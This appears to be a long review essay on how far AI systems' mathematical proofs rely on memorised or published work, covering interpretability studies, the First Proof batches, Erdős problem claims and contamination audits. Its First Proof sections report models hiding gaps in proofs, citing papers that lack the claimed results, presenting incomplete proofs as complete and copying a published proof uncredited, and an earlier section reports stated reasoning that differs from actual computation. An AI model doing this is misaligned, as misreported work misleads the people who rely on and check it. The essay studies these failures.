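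When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, but had learned to add in a different way. Similarly, a model writing a motivated proof could give a sensible reason for choosing four colours, even though that reason played no part in its choice.

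IAIFI, a US institute for research on AI and physics, describes a competing account of addition, in which models may store a number partly as positions on several dials, such as one that repeats every 10 and records the last digit. Models could then add by turning the dials, which would be closer to a general algorithm than to a collection of rules. This account also explains how a model gets the last digit of 36 + 59, since 9 steps on from 6 is 5 on a dial with ten positions.

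These studies are hard to extend to longer problems. Anthropic's method examines a more readable copy of part of the model, called a replacement model in the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from the successes.

Automating the work has not solved this problem. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used a language model to label the internal steps in about 200 additions. Only 12 of its 1,885 labels named an arithmetic mechanism, and most of the rest described the digits and symbols on the page. The labels still scored well on standard quality measures. An automatic account of how a model found a proof could therefore score well without explaining the mathematics.

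### Separating recall from reasoning

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to remove a model's memorised text without damaging its other abilities. They studied OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public, and estimated how much its average error would rise if they changed different combinations of its weights (parameters).

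A combination that many texts rely on has a large effect on the average. One that helps the model recite a single passage may be essential for that passage but hardly affects the average. The researchers therefore removed the combinations with the smallest average effects from three of the model's layers, then compared its scores with those from before the edit:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
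|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edit hardly affected logical reasoning, which therefore doesn't seem to depend on the weights the model uses to recite text. It impaired arithmetic more than factual recall. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original and correctly found 80 and 160 sheep for the other two cities, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

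This doesn't show that the model had memorised its sums. Merullo and colleagues accept that precise calculation may simply need specialised weights that few other tasks use. The rules Nikankin and colleagues found would fit that explanation, because each rule helps with only some calculations and most text contains no calculations.

Writing a proof can require logic, calculation and the recall of earlier theorems, so the edit would probably affect some parts more than others. The model's accuracy hardly changed on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the names of company chief executives. It might likewise keep famous theorems and lose obscure lemmas, though the researchers did not test proofs.

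### Longer mathematical reasoning

In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to harder problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to mathematics and coding problems, then estimated which solutions and sentences had helped it most. Difficult problems influenced its mathematical reasoning more than easy ones. Backtracking was especially influential, as one would expect if Gowers is right about the value of failed attempts.

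The researchers did not retrain the model to check the backtracking result, but they did so for a related one. Many of the solutions include a search for another approach after the correct answer. When the researchers removed these passages and retrained the model, its score on MATH-500 fell from 77.2% to 73.8%. In another test, they replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard coding problems with easy ones. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 10% to 20%, but this was a gain of only three problems, and the opposite replacement also raised the score slightly.

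Long written reasoning can also hide shortcuts. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) cites one study that traced many errors in written reasoning to memorised sequences of nearby words. Another found that models trained on long solutions often took shortcuts instead of carrying out the steps they wrote.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition to determine from a model's internal activity whether a correct solution depends on such a shortcut. The problems are olympiad-level, and half were previously unpublished. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions, such as a geometry problem with different side lengths.

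The organisers first tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. One used the model's internal activity just before it started its answer and was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other measured the model's confidence as it wrote its reasoning and was right 69% of the time. Both figures were uncertain by 7 to 10 percentage points, so the first method's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The organisers scheduled the competition's final results for December 2026.

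None of these studies traces how a model found a research proof. Most cover short calculations in models that are small or old by current standards, and scaling up the methods would take a lot of computation. According to Ruis and colleagues, ranking all of a model's training documents for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining the model. For a proof, researchers would also need to score the sentence that introduces the main idea separately, because routine steps make up most of the text. Even then, a ranking of pretraining documents would leave out whatever the model learned from its own attempts during reinforcement learning.

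## Research problems with unpublished proofs

A model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody has posted. Mathematicians often have such proofs, because they may prove a lemma long before finishing the paper that will contain it. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute statements that they have proved but not made public, and AI systems try to prove them. The project has run three rounds, or batches, in February, June and October 2026.

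### The first batch

Eleven mathematicians started *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), which presents ten questions from fields such as algebraic topology and numerical linear algebra. Most came from lemmas in larger works, and each had a human proof of roughly five pages or less. The organisers posted the answers online in encrypted form and made them readable on 13 February, about a week after releasing the questions. Models could search the internet, since no readable answers were online before then.

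The organisers had first tested about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI, and kept only those for which the models found no earlier answer. They switched off the setting that lets the companies train on chats, but Google still stored the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

Anyone could take part, with any amount of human help, and the organisers set no grading scheme. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the models collectively solved at least six of the ten problems. It adds that some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and that it was not always clear how much mathematicians had guided the models.

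A collective total like this resembles pass@k with an unknown k, because it counts a problem as solved if any participant's model succeeded. OpenAI's *First Proof?* (2026) presented attempts at all ten problems. But according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, people chose the best of a few attempts for some problems, and the process was not a properly controlled evaluation. The best public models struggled with many of the problems in the organisers' own tests, which gave each model one attempt per problem.

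### The second batch

For the next round, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran every test themselves. They asked contributors for results that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. Before testing began, each contributor also described in writing what was new in the proof and how hard it had been to find.

The contributors then screened their problems with several models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, through a service that kept no data, giving each model 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two candidates as a result. For one, a model immediately reduced the problem to a published result. For the other, a model found a reference from which the answer followed quickly, and the contributor withdrew the problem.

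The models solved none of the ten remaining problems. The batch is therefore probably harder than a typical set of short research lemmas, and less closely related to published results. The screening could not remove every problem closely related to a published result, though, since it caught only those where the models found the connection in half an hour.

Four systems took part. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to attempt, check and revise a solution. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, and a harness from UCLA relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Momus, from Princeton, used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

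Thirty expert referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees read each solution, and the organisers combined their reports into one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as passes. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, even if its citations were poor, so a system could pass with an argument it had copied without credit.

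At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. This table compares the results with the time people had spent, where the contributors gave it:

| Problem | Human effort | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Several days | 3 |
| 2. Discrete geometry | About 4 years, on and off, for an earlier version | 3 |
| 3. Discrete probability | Not given | 1 |
| 4. Metric geometry | 2 weeks, at a third of working time | 0 |
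| 5. Stochastic equations | 4–5 weeks | 1 |
| 6. Lattice theory | 4–5 months | 2 |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 |
| 8. Matroids | Not given | 0 |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Not given | 3 |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | 2–3 weeks (estimate for a strong graduate student) | 0 |

ProofCouncil got passing marks on six problems, UCLA's harness and ChatGPT on five each, and Momus on one. ProofCouncil produced nothing for the lattice problem because of errors in OpenAI's service, and the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved that one too. Howlett (2026) therefore gives the best score as "six or seven" in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

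### A translated proof

The geometry problem came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University. It concerns Möbius bands, strips of paper given a half twist and joined at the ends. They become harder to make as the strip gets shorter relative to its width. In 2025, Schwartz published a proof that a smooth paper band must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide if it doesn't pass through itself. The question of how short the strip could be had been open for almost 50 years.

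For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper with flat triangles that can stretch. Each triangle has one edge along the border of the strip, and the map into space must shorten that edge and lengthen the other two. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit. His published theorem does not apply directly because it is about paper, which doesn't stretch. A solver would have to find a new proof, or recognise that the old one was relevant and adapt it. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could do this fairly quickly, but that someone who did not might need years.

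Three systems succeeded, all by translating Schwartz's proof. Parts of ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line, using his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, without citing him. The solution from UCLA's harness cited two older works but not Schwartz's. ChatGPT cited him, but not for the part that followed his argument. Abouzaid and colleagues say they would have flagged such a solution for plagiarism if a person had submitted it. Momus failed because it applied Schwartz's theorem as if the triangles could not stretch.

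A similar argument alone would be weak evidence of borrowing, but an independent solver is very unlikely to choose the same four letters and the same unusual terms. The copied labels do not show whether a model learned the proof in training or read it during the test, because the computers running the harnesses could download papers.

This is contamination by a published method, even though the problem and its solution were both new. The systems did some mathematics of their own. They adapted the argument to a different kind of map, and ProofCouncil built a band from six triangles in a way that surprised the referees. But the central idea came from the paper, and Schwartz estimates that this idea reduces years of work to a fairly quick solution.

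### A route the contributors had not taken

Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti contributed the problem on stochastic equations, which describes a line whose height changes over time. The line smooths out as heat does, random noise jolts every point, and an infinitely sharp push acts wherever the height is zero. The task was to decide whether the line can settle into more than one long-run statistical pattern, and the correct answer is no.

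The contributors wrote that the push was too irregular for the classical methods one might try. One of these uses Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random process with and without an added push. They used newer methods instead, and said that the proof had required people with different expertise.

ProofCouncil made a classical approach work. It used the stochastic sewing lemma, a published tool that controls an irregular quantity by adding up estimates over short stretches of time, to show that the total effect of the push is mild enough for an argument based on Girsanov's theorem. That argument shows that any outcome with probability zero in the long-run pattern without the push also has probability zero at any later time with the push. A standard argument then shows that there is only one long-run pattern. The intermediate result is somewhat stronger than the one in the human proof,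 and all three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

Both main tools were in the literature, and the human proof also drew on a stochastic sewing lemma. The solution therefore combines known methods in a new way. Still, the referees judged the proof novel, and it succeeded with a kind of argument that three specialists had thought unsuitable. This makes it much better evidence of generalisation than the translated Möbius proof.

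ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed on the same problem when it worked alone. It cited a result that holds for almost every starting position as if it held for every one, but the hard part of the problem was covering every position. ProofCouncil's attempt cost $313 and ChatGPT's cost $11, so ProofCouncil probably succeeded because of its repeated attempts and checks.

The lattice problem is also good evidence of generalisation. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy believed that their argument was rather novel and said there was little literature on the conjecture behind it. UCLA's harness and ChatGPT both produced essentially flawless proofs. ChatGPT's cost $11 and followed the same general strategy as the unpublished human proof. Greene and McCoy spent 4–5 months, but part of their work was discovering what they could prove, while the models received the finished statement, so the comparison is not quite fair.

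### A problem that defeated every system

Larry Guth of MIT contributed the problem in metric geometry. It is about stretching and folding one four-dimensional box, with sides R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ R₃ ≤ R₄, so that it covers another, with sides S₁ ≤ S₂ ≤ S₃ ≤ S₄. The map must send the boundary of the first box to the boundary of the second, cover the second box once overall, and never increase the area of a surface. The task was to prove that, for some fixed constant k > 0, if R₁ ≤ kS₁, then either

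R₃R₄ > kS₃S₄ or R₁R₂R₃R₄ > kS₁S₂^(1/2)S₃^(3/2)S₄

If the first box is very thin, it must have a large enough face or a large enough volume. The required volume is proportional to the second box's volume times √(S₃/S₂).

Guth's proof chooses a rectangle inside the second box and studies the part of the first box that the map sends outside that rectangle. This part has extra topological structure, which constrains the map. The technique for measuring this structure was already published, and the main new idea was to apply it to this problem.

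No system found the proof. ProofCouncil spent $951 on the problem, more than on any other. It went somewhat beyond the literature and found some of the ideas in Guth's proof, but ended with an inequality that it didn't justify. UCLA's harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. ChatGPT cited an earlier paper by Guth for essentially the theorem it had to prove, but that paper contains no such statement. Momus began with two inequalities that are false because doubling the dimensions of both boxes would multiply one side of each inequality by 16 and the other by 32.

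Guth had needed the equivalent of less than a week's full-time work, whereas the systems solved a version of a problem that had taken Schwartz years. Human effort is therefore a poor guide to what these systems can do. The Chinese news report *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026) quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, as saying that the unsolved problems may not be harder, only further from the literature in their subject and method of proof. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team said that the models missed a key idea on some problems, and on others had the right approach but could not complete the details. Distance from the literature would explain the contrast between Schwartz's problem and Guth's, but it does not easily explain the success on the lattice problem.

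A system can also fail to notice a useful connection to published work. The probability problem concerns independent coins that each land heads with probability p and have weights adding up to 1. The question is for which p the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. The contributors' main idea was to connect this to a conjecture in combinatorics, which let them use a known theorem to prove the inequality for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil derived a condition that nearly restated that conjecture but did not recognise the conjecture. It still passed, with a proof for values such as p = 1/k and an apparently new one for p = 2/k when k is at least 6.

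### Detailed where it is easy

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, many referees complained that the solutions tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail but gloss over the hardest ones, either by calling them "standard arguments" or by citing papers that do not contain the claim. On the matroid problem, ChatGPT wrote at length about easy material but covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph. On the probability problem, UCLA's harness and ChatGPT both relied on two lemmas that do not seem to be in the sources they cited. The referees found a counterexample to one of the lemmas in UCLA's version. A slightly weaker form of the same lemma in ChatGPT's version is an open conjecture.

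This pattern fits Gowers's prediction that errors would cluster in unexplained constructions and their justifications. Some correct solutions also read like the papers he criticises. One referee called the technical arguments in UCLA's lattice proof "unmotivated" and hard to check line by line. Another wrote that ChatGPT's proof used the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

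But any solver who fails to prove a theorem is likely to fail at the hardest step, whatever texts it learned from. Hiding the gap is more telling, and the second batch suggests that this depends partly on how people use the model. UCLA's harness and ChatGPT used the same underlying model, and therefore had the same training data. On the stochastic equation, UCLA's solution was labelled incomplete, while ChatGPT's was presented as complete. OpenAI's prompt had told the model "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", which may have encouraged it to hide gaps.

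The referees' complaint is therefore weak evidence that published proofs are the cause. It shows that models imitate the form of a proof when they cannot supply the content, but it does not show that better training data would have helped them find the missing idea.

### The third batch

The third batch allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty referees again graded anonymous solutions, but now gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores so that a system would do better to give no answer than a wrong one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, explain that scores ran from −1 to 1, and that a solution counted as correct if the referees' average was at least 0.5. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind each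 system:

| System | Main models | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, one prompt per problem | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

At least one system solved each of the ten problems. Only ProofCouncil solved the problems on flow entropy and Tyurin mirrors. It failed only the problem on geodesic boundaries, which GPT-6 Astra passed with a score of 0.67. A harness does not always help, since MerLean used GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than that model did with a single prompt. Siege withheld five answers, and two of the five it submitted failed.

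Humanize was the only entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. All its solutions had major errors, and reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean could search the web. The human proofs were not online, but related papers were, so the systems' results do not show how much the models had already learned and how much they looked up. Citations had improved but still did not reliably show where an argument came from. Referees found the citations adequate in 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's.

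None of the three scores measures novelty, which the referees had assessed in the second batch. A translated proof, like the one for Möbius bands, counts as much towards a correctness score as a new route, like the one for the stochastic equation. The total of nine therefore shows how often ProofCouncil could prove new statements, but not how often it needed a new idea.

### What ten problems can show

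A combined score out of 30 would have no clear meaning because the tests changed between the three batches. In the first batch, participants ran their own tests and could help their models, while in the later ones the organisers ran public models without human input. The page limit for the human proofs rose from five to eight and then twelve. The grading changed from informal discussion to four verdicts and then to numerical scores, with a new penalty for wrong answers.

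Comparisons between batches are uncertain for the same reasons. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in the third batch than in the second. For ProofCouncil, this is true only if its second score includes the lattice problem, for which it submitted nothing. Chance could also explain a difference of two, since a system with a 60% chance of solving each problem in both batches would typically get scores about two apart.

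Even a score of nine out of ten is consistent with a wide range of success rates. A system that solves only 60% of such problems would still get at least nine right about 5% of the time. But one correct proof is enough to show that models can do more than repeat proofs from their training data, and both later batches contain several.

First Proof's problems are less suited to testing whether models lack a "nose" for promising directions. In the earlier calculation, poor pruning mattered most in long searches, but First Proof selects results with short proofs. A short proof can still be hard to find, as Guth's problem shows, but the set excludes any result whose proof needs a hundred pages of new theory. Contributors had also chosen a statement worth proving and knew a solution existed.

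Each batch is a clean test only until the organisers publish the answers. Jiang and colleagues ran their own system, Ansatz, on the second batch and counted all ten problems as passes, including Guth's and one partial result. A language model, not expert referees, judged those proofs. The human solutions had also been public since 10 June, the same day the problems appeared.

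## Published proofs as a source of apparently new solutions

First Proof's contributors know that their proofs were unpublished because they wrote them. A database of open problems, by contrast, may list a problem as unsolved only because its editors don't know of the paper that solves it.

### How a published proof can lie behind a new answer

Someone may have proved the same theorem in different words. Graph theorists ask whether a network has a perfect matching, which is a way to pair off all its points so that a line joins each pair. If the points are the squares of a chessboard without two opposite corners, and lines join neighbouring squares, a perfect matching is the same as a covering by dominoes. A model could take the answer from a graph theory text that never mentions dominoes, and a search for the puzzle's wording would not find that text.

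The literature may also contain a proof of a closely analogous result that can be adapted, as Schwartz's proof about Möbius bands was in First Proof. Or the missing step may be a lemma from another field, and then the solver has to notice that the lemma applies and restate the problem so that it does.

Ren tested such translations on 120 recent conjectures, mostly in combinatorics. EULER solved an average of 7.2 without any special help. It averaged 8.0 when given a translation into the terms of another field along with that field's relevant theorems, 7.8 when given a tool from the other field, such as an algorithm or a checker, and 12.8 when given both. The right theorems therefore helped little unless EULER could also carry out the other field's methods.

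In all these cases, the model may have met the published work in training or found it by searching the web during the attempt. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers. In the first round, the model called its web search tool a median of 18 times per conjecture. Some answers read more like literature reviews than attempts at a proof, so the researchers switched off web search for the two later rounds.

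Even then, the models drew on the literature, and the median answer still cited two outside results. Named theorems and results made up about 20% of citations in the first round and about 60% in the later ones, when the models had to recall them or take them from the earlier attempts they were shown.

### The ten Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that tracks the more than one thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of a solution.

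One of the ten was Problem 339, about sums of distinct elements from a set of whole numbers. Three mathematicians had published a solution in 2003. A few days before Weil's post, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had correctly described this as a successful literature search. The search was useful because no one at the site had known of the paper, so the problem was listed there as open.

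Contributors to the site later set up a public wiki that distinguishes AI solutions with no known predecessor from those for which someone later found an earlier solution, and lists literature finds separately. Google DeepMind researchers made a similar distinction in early 2026, after running a Gemini-based system on 700 problems the site listed as open. They reported progress on 13. For eight of these, the solution was already in the literature, and for the other five the system produced a seemingly new one.

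A solution's category can change, as it did for Problem 281, which is about covering the whole numbers with repeating patterns. GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof in January 2026, when no earlier solution was known. A reader then noticed that the result follows from two much older theorems, one of which Erdős himself had published with Harold Davenport in 1936. The problem was therefore easier than its status suggested, but the model's proof took a different route, so it had not simply copied the older argument.

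The "no known predecessor" category can therefore shrink as people keep looking. Suppose 40% of AI solutions have a published predecessor, and reviewers find three-quarters of those predecessors. Reviewers will then find no predecessor for 70% of the solutions, but one in seven of these will actually have one.

Lists of recent conjectures have the same problem. Jenne and colleagues started with 2,261 conjectures that one model had labelled as open, and removed 337 of them after a second check by a stronger model.

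### Measuring the leak

Researchers have tried to find such predecessors before a test begins. The arXivMath test consists of questions with definite answers, drawn from the abstracts of the previous month's mathematics papers. According to Jenne and colleagues, its makers reviewed 20 questions that had passed their initial filters and found that six (30%) were potentially answerable from earlier work that the papers cited. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly be between about 12% and 54%.

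*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a filter for this problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reads the whole paper that a question comes from and discards the question if its answer could reasonably be inferred from the work cited. For example, if a paper proves a well-known conjecture that some quantity equals 2, a model can answer "2" without knowing the proof. This filter, several others and a human review reduce about 200 candidate questions a month to about 30. GPT-5.5 still answered 74% of the questions correctly without web search, so obvious hints in the cited papers are unlikely to explain most of its success. But the filter cannot catch an earlier result that the authors did not cite, perhaps because they did not know about it.

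Ren's audit of EULER goes further by distinguishing material that merely resembles a conjecture from material that would help settle it. The screening raised 146 alerts for matching statements, close paraphrases, matching titles or shared named objects. Two curators, who had not seen the system's results, then looked for material that would substantially shorten the search, such as a proof idea, a clue to a counterexample or a theorem that contained the answer. They found it in only 23 cases. The team replaced 18 of the conjectures and blocked five approaches to others.

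As a check, the team put the 23 items back. The average number of conjectures solved rose from 12.8 to 14.9, mostly because of matching titles and direct clues to known counterexamples. Leaving this material in would have inflated the result by about a sixth. The team would also have overstated the number of harmful cases about sixfold if it had treated every alert as contamination. The curators could only judge material that the screening had flagged, so both steps might have missed a proof written in unfamiliar terms.

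Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALTCS*, tested whether models had already seen the theorems in their benchmark, which come from 143 papers accepted at leading theoretical computer science conferences in 2025 and 2026. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 parts of theorem statements, the openings of proofs and anonymised descriptions of results, and asked them to supply the rest without searching for the papers. The completions were less than 9.6% similar to the originals, which the researchers took as a sign of relatively low contamination.

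The result is good evidence that the models could not recite these papers, but much weaker evidence about whether they had learned the ideas. Many of the 2025 papers were public long before either model came out, so the models may have trained on them and still been unable to reproduce the wording. When Claude Opus 5 was given a complete theorem and asked to outline a proof, an automatic judge scored it 68.7 out of 100. It might have worked out those outlines or remembered the strategies without the wording, and a completion test cannot distinguish the two.

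Titles can also be used to test for memorisation. If a model can describe a paper from its title alone, the paper was probably in its training data. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, used a title-based test to screen out memorised papers before measuring how well models could generate the main ideas of recent deep learning papers. The 87 papers in their final test date from 1 May to 6 September 2026, but the training data of one of the models, Claude Fable 5.1, runs to June 2026, so dates alone could not rule out memorisation. Title tests can err in both directions. A model may guess the idea of an unseen paper from an informative title, or it may fail to connect a method it has learned with the title of the paper it came from.

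### Did the models follow Euclid?

The opposite approach is to choose proofs that models have almost certainly read and see whether the models repeat them. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with Euclid's *Elements*, whose 465 propositions are among the most widely reproduced in mathematics. For each proposition, a model received the statement and a list of the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it could use, but not Euclid's proof. The researchers compared the resulting proofs with those in Thomas Heath's classic English translation.

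An AI judge sorted the proofs by route, and human experts checked the proofs it had marked as wrong and a sample of those it had marked as different. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are averages over three runs, after the model had replaced a few incorrect proofs:

| Model | Same route, same citations | Same route, different detail | Different route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.6% | 68.2% | 27.2% |
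| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.0% | 86.7% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.9% | 63.4% | 34.6% |

The models mostly followed Euclid's route but rarely cited exactly the same set of results along the way. Li and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of citations, A and B, by dividing the number of results in both by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If Heath's proof cites five results and a model's proof cites six, with three in common, the overlap is 3/8, or about 0.38. The overlap averaged about 0.37 between Claude Opus 4.6 and Heath, and about 0.68 between two of the model's own runs.

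Much of the difference arose because the models went back to definitions and axioms more often than Heath. These made up about 40% of Opus's citations, compared with 13% of Heath's. Euclid proves Proposition 5.18, about ratios, by contradiction from three earlier propositions, but the model checked the definition of equal ratios directly. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions barely changed its citations. Part of the gap probably arose because the models had to list everything they used, while Heath leaves many definitions implicit.

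Following Euclid's route is weak evidence of recall, since a short proposition may have only one natural proof. The share of proofs that took a different route rose from 10% for the propositions with the shortest proofs in Heath to 69% for those with the longest. This could be because longer proofs leave more choices or because they are harder to remember.

The study is more informative about how to detect borrowing. Most of Opus's proofs followed the same argument as a famous text, yet the average overlap in citations was only about 0.37, partly because Opus cited many results that Heath does not. Someone who looked for borrowing by comparing citations could therefore miss proofs that follow a published argument.

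### What did the system add?

Almost no human proof would count as new if every ingredient had to be new. A more useful test is what remained to be done given the relevant papers.

The ten Erdős problems required almost nothing from the solver beyond recognising that the papers solved them. Translating a known proof to a new problem requires the solver to notice the analogy and repair the steps that no longer work. Combining known tools in a new way can require much more, and experts may not have expected the tools to work together. One can also ask how much an OpenAI model added to published work when it disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026.

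A solution can also add little even when it doesn't borrow anyone's proof. The models that Jenne and colleagues tested proposed 70 counterexamples. Of those from the first two rounds that passed an automatic check, a model classed about 60% as examples a specialist would routinely try and the rest as standard constructions. Some exploited careless wording. One refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group (the group with one element), which the conjecture's authors may well have meant to exclude. The few counterexamples from the third round typically involved longer arguments or less obvious changes to known constructions.

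Choosing which statement to prove is also a contribution, but most tests supply the statement. When Wang and colleagues had models propose their own theorems in computer science, only 6 of 64 passed both expert review and a proof check.

Failing to cite a source is a separate fault from lacking originality. An uncredited adaptation of a paper breaches academic standards but may still have required difficult work, and a fully cited proof may add nothing to its sources.

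The method of Wen and colleagues suggests a way to measure a paper's contribution. A model tries to reach an idea by asking multiple-choice questions, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model, which knows the idea, picks the answers. If the first model gave an answer probability p, that answer provides −log₂ p bits of information, so an answer with a probability of 30% provides about 1.7 bits. If the answers provide K bits in total, the first model would have reached the idea without help with probability at least 2⁻ᴷ.

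Suppose a model needs 30 bits of guidance to find the key step of a proof, but only 10 after reading a certain paper. The paper then supplied roughly 20 bits, which raises the guaranteed chance of success from about one in a billion to about one in a thousand. The difference is an estimate, because better questions might lower either number. The comparison would also require a model that had not already learned the paper in training. Wen and colleagues applied the method to deep learning, not to mathematical proofs, and found that Claude Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits per idea.

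Outsiders can rarely establish that last condition. Ren accepts that even EULER's screening cannot prove that a private training collection contains no related statement, proof sketch or discussion. Finding a matching paper establishes that a source existed but not that the model used it, and searchers who find no match may have missed one.

Developers could do more than outsiders to check whether a solution draws on published proofs. They could search their training data for the objects and lemmas in the proof, and publish what they find. They could also give the problem to an earlier model whose training data ended before a suspected source appeared. If that model solved it too, the source was not necessary, though a failure would be harder to interpret.

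## Open problems solved by AI

A model that solves an open problem cannot be recalling the solution, unless someone had already published one that experts missed, as happened with some of the Erdős problems. But it may still be recalling the method. To judge whether it is, we need to know what specialists think of the arguments and how often the same models fail, and we can learn little about the failure rate from famous successes.

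### A random sample of conjectures

Jenne and colleagues tested models on a random sample of conjectures, which avoids judging the models only by their best results. They drew the sample from OpenConjecture, their collection of conjectures from mathematics papers posted since February 2026. They took one conjecture from each of 200 papers, so a paper with dozens of conjectures counted no more than any other. Three OpenAI models then worked in turn, with the second and third attempting the conjectures still unresolved and receiving the earlier attempts.

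| Round | Model | Tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |

In total, the models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, at a median cost of less than $2 per conjecture in each round. A fresh copy of the same model then reviewed each answer, and 84% passed. That is about 105 answers, or just over half of the sample. No expert checked the answers, and a model may well miss its own mistakes, so Jenne and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a rate of newly solved problems.

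Many of the answers also add little, since the approved counterexamples from the first two rounds were mostly standard examples. The first model was instructed to read each conjecture as its authors intended, but a significant share of these counterexamples still seemed to rely on imprecise wording. One was a network with a single point, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample".

Nine of the proofs settled conjectures that somebody had already proved in a later paper or a revision, although three of the nine included an independent argument. Across all three rounds, 340 of the 410 responses introduced no new definition, a rough sign that the models seldom invented concepts.

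In the third round, proofs outnumbered counterexamples for the first time, by 11 to six. Seven of the proofs built on partial results from the earlier rounds, and the other four took a new approach. The counterexamples changed too, and the reviewing model rated five of the six as nontrivial modifications of known examples. The third model was stronger, had more notes to work from and was given only conjectures that two earlier attempts had left unsettled, so the experiment cannot show which of these explains the change.

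The unresolved attempts in the third round contained a median of eight proved statements, and Jenne and colleagues say that reading such attempts gives the impression that a solution is almost complete. But attempts with more proved statements were no more likely to lead to a solution in the next round. Gowers similarly complained that ChatGPT 5.6 Pro kept reducing his questions to narrower ones without getting closer to an answer. The number of proved statements is a crude measure of progress, but the data on these attempts are better evidence than one person's conversations that a model's apparent progress can mislead.

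### From unit distances to 3SUM

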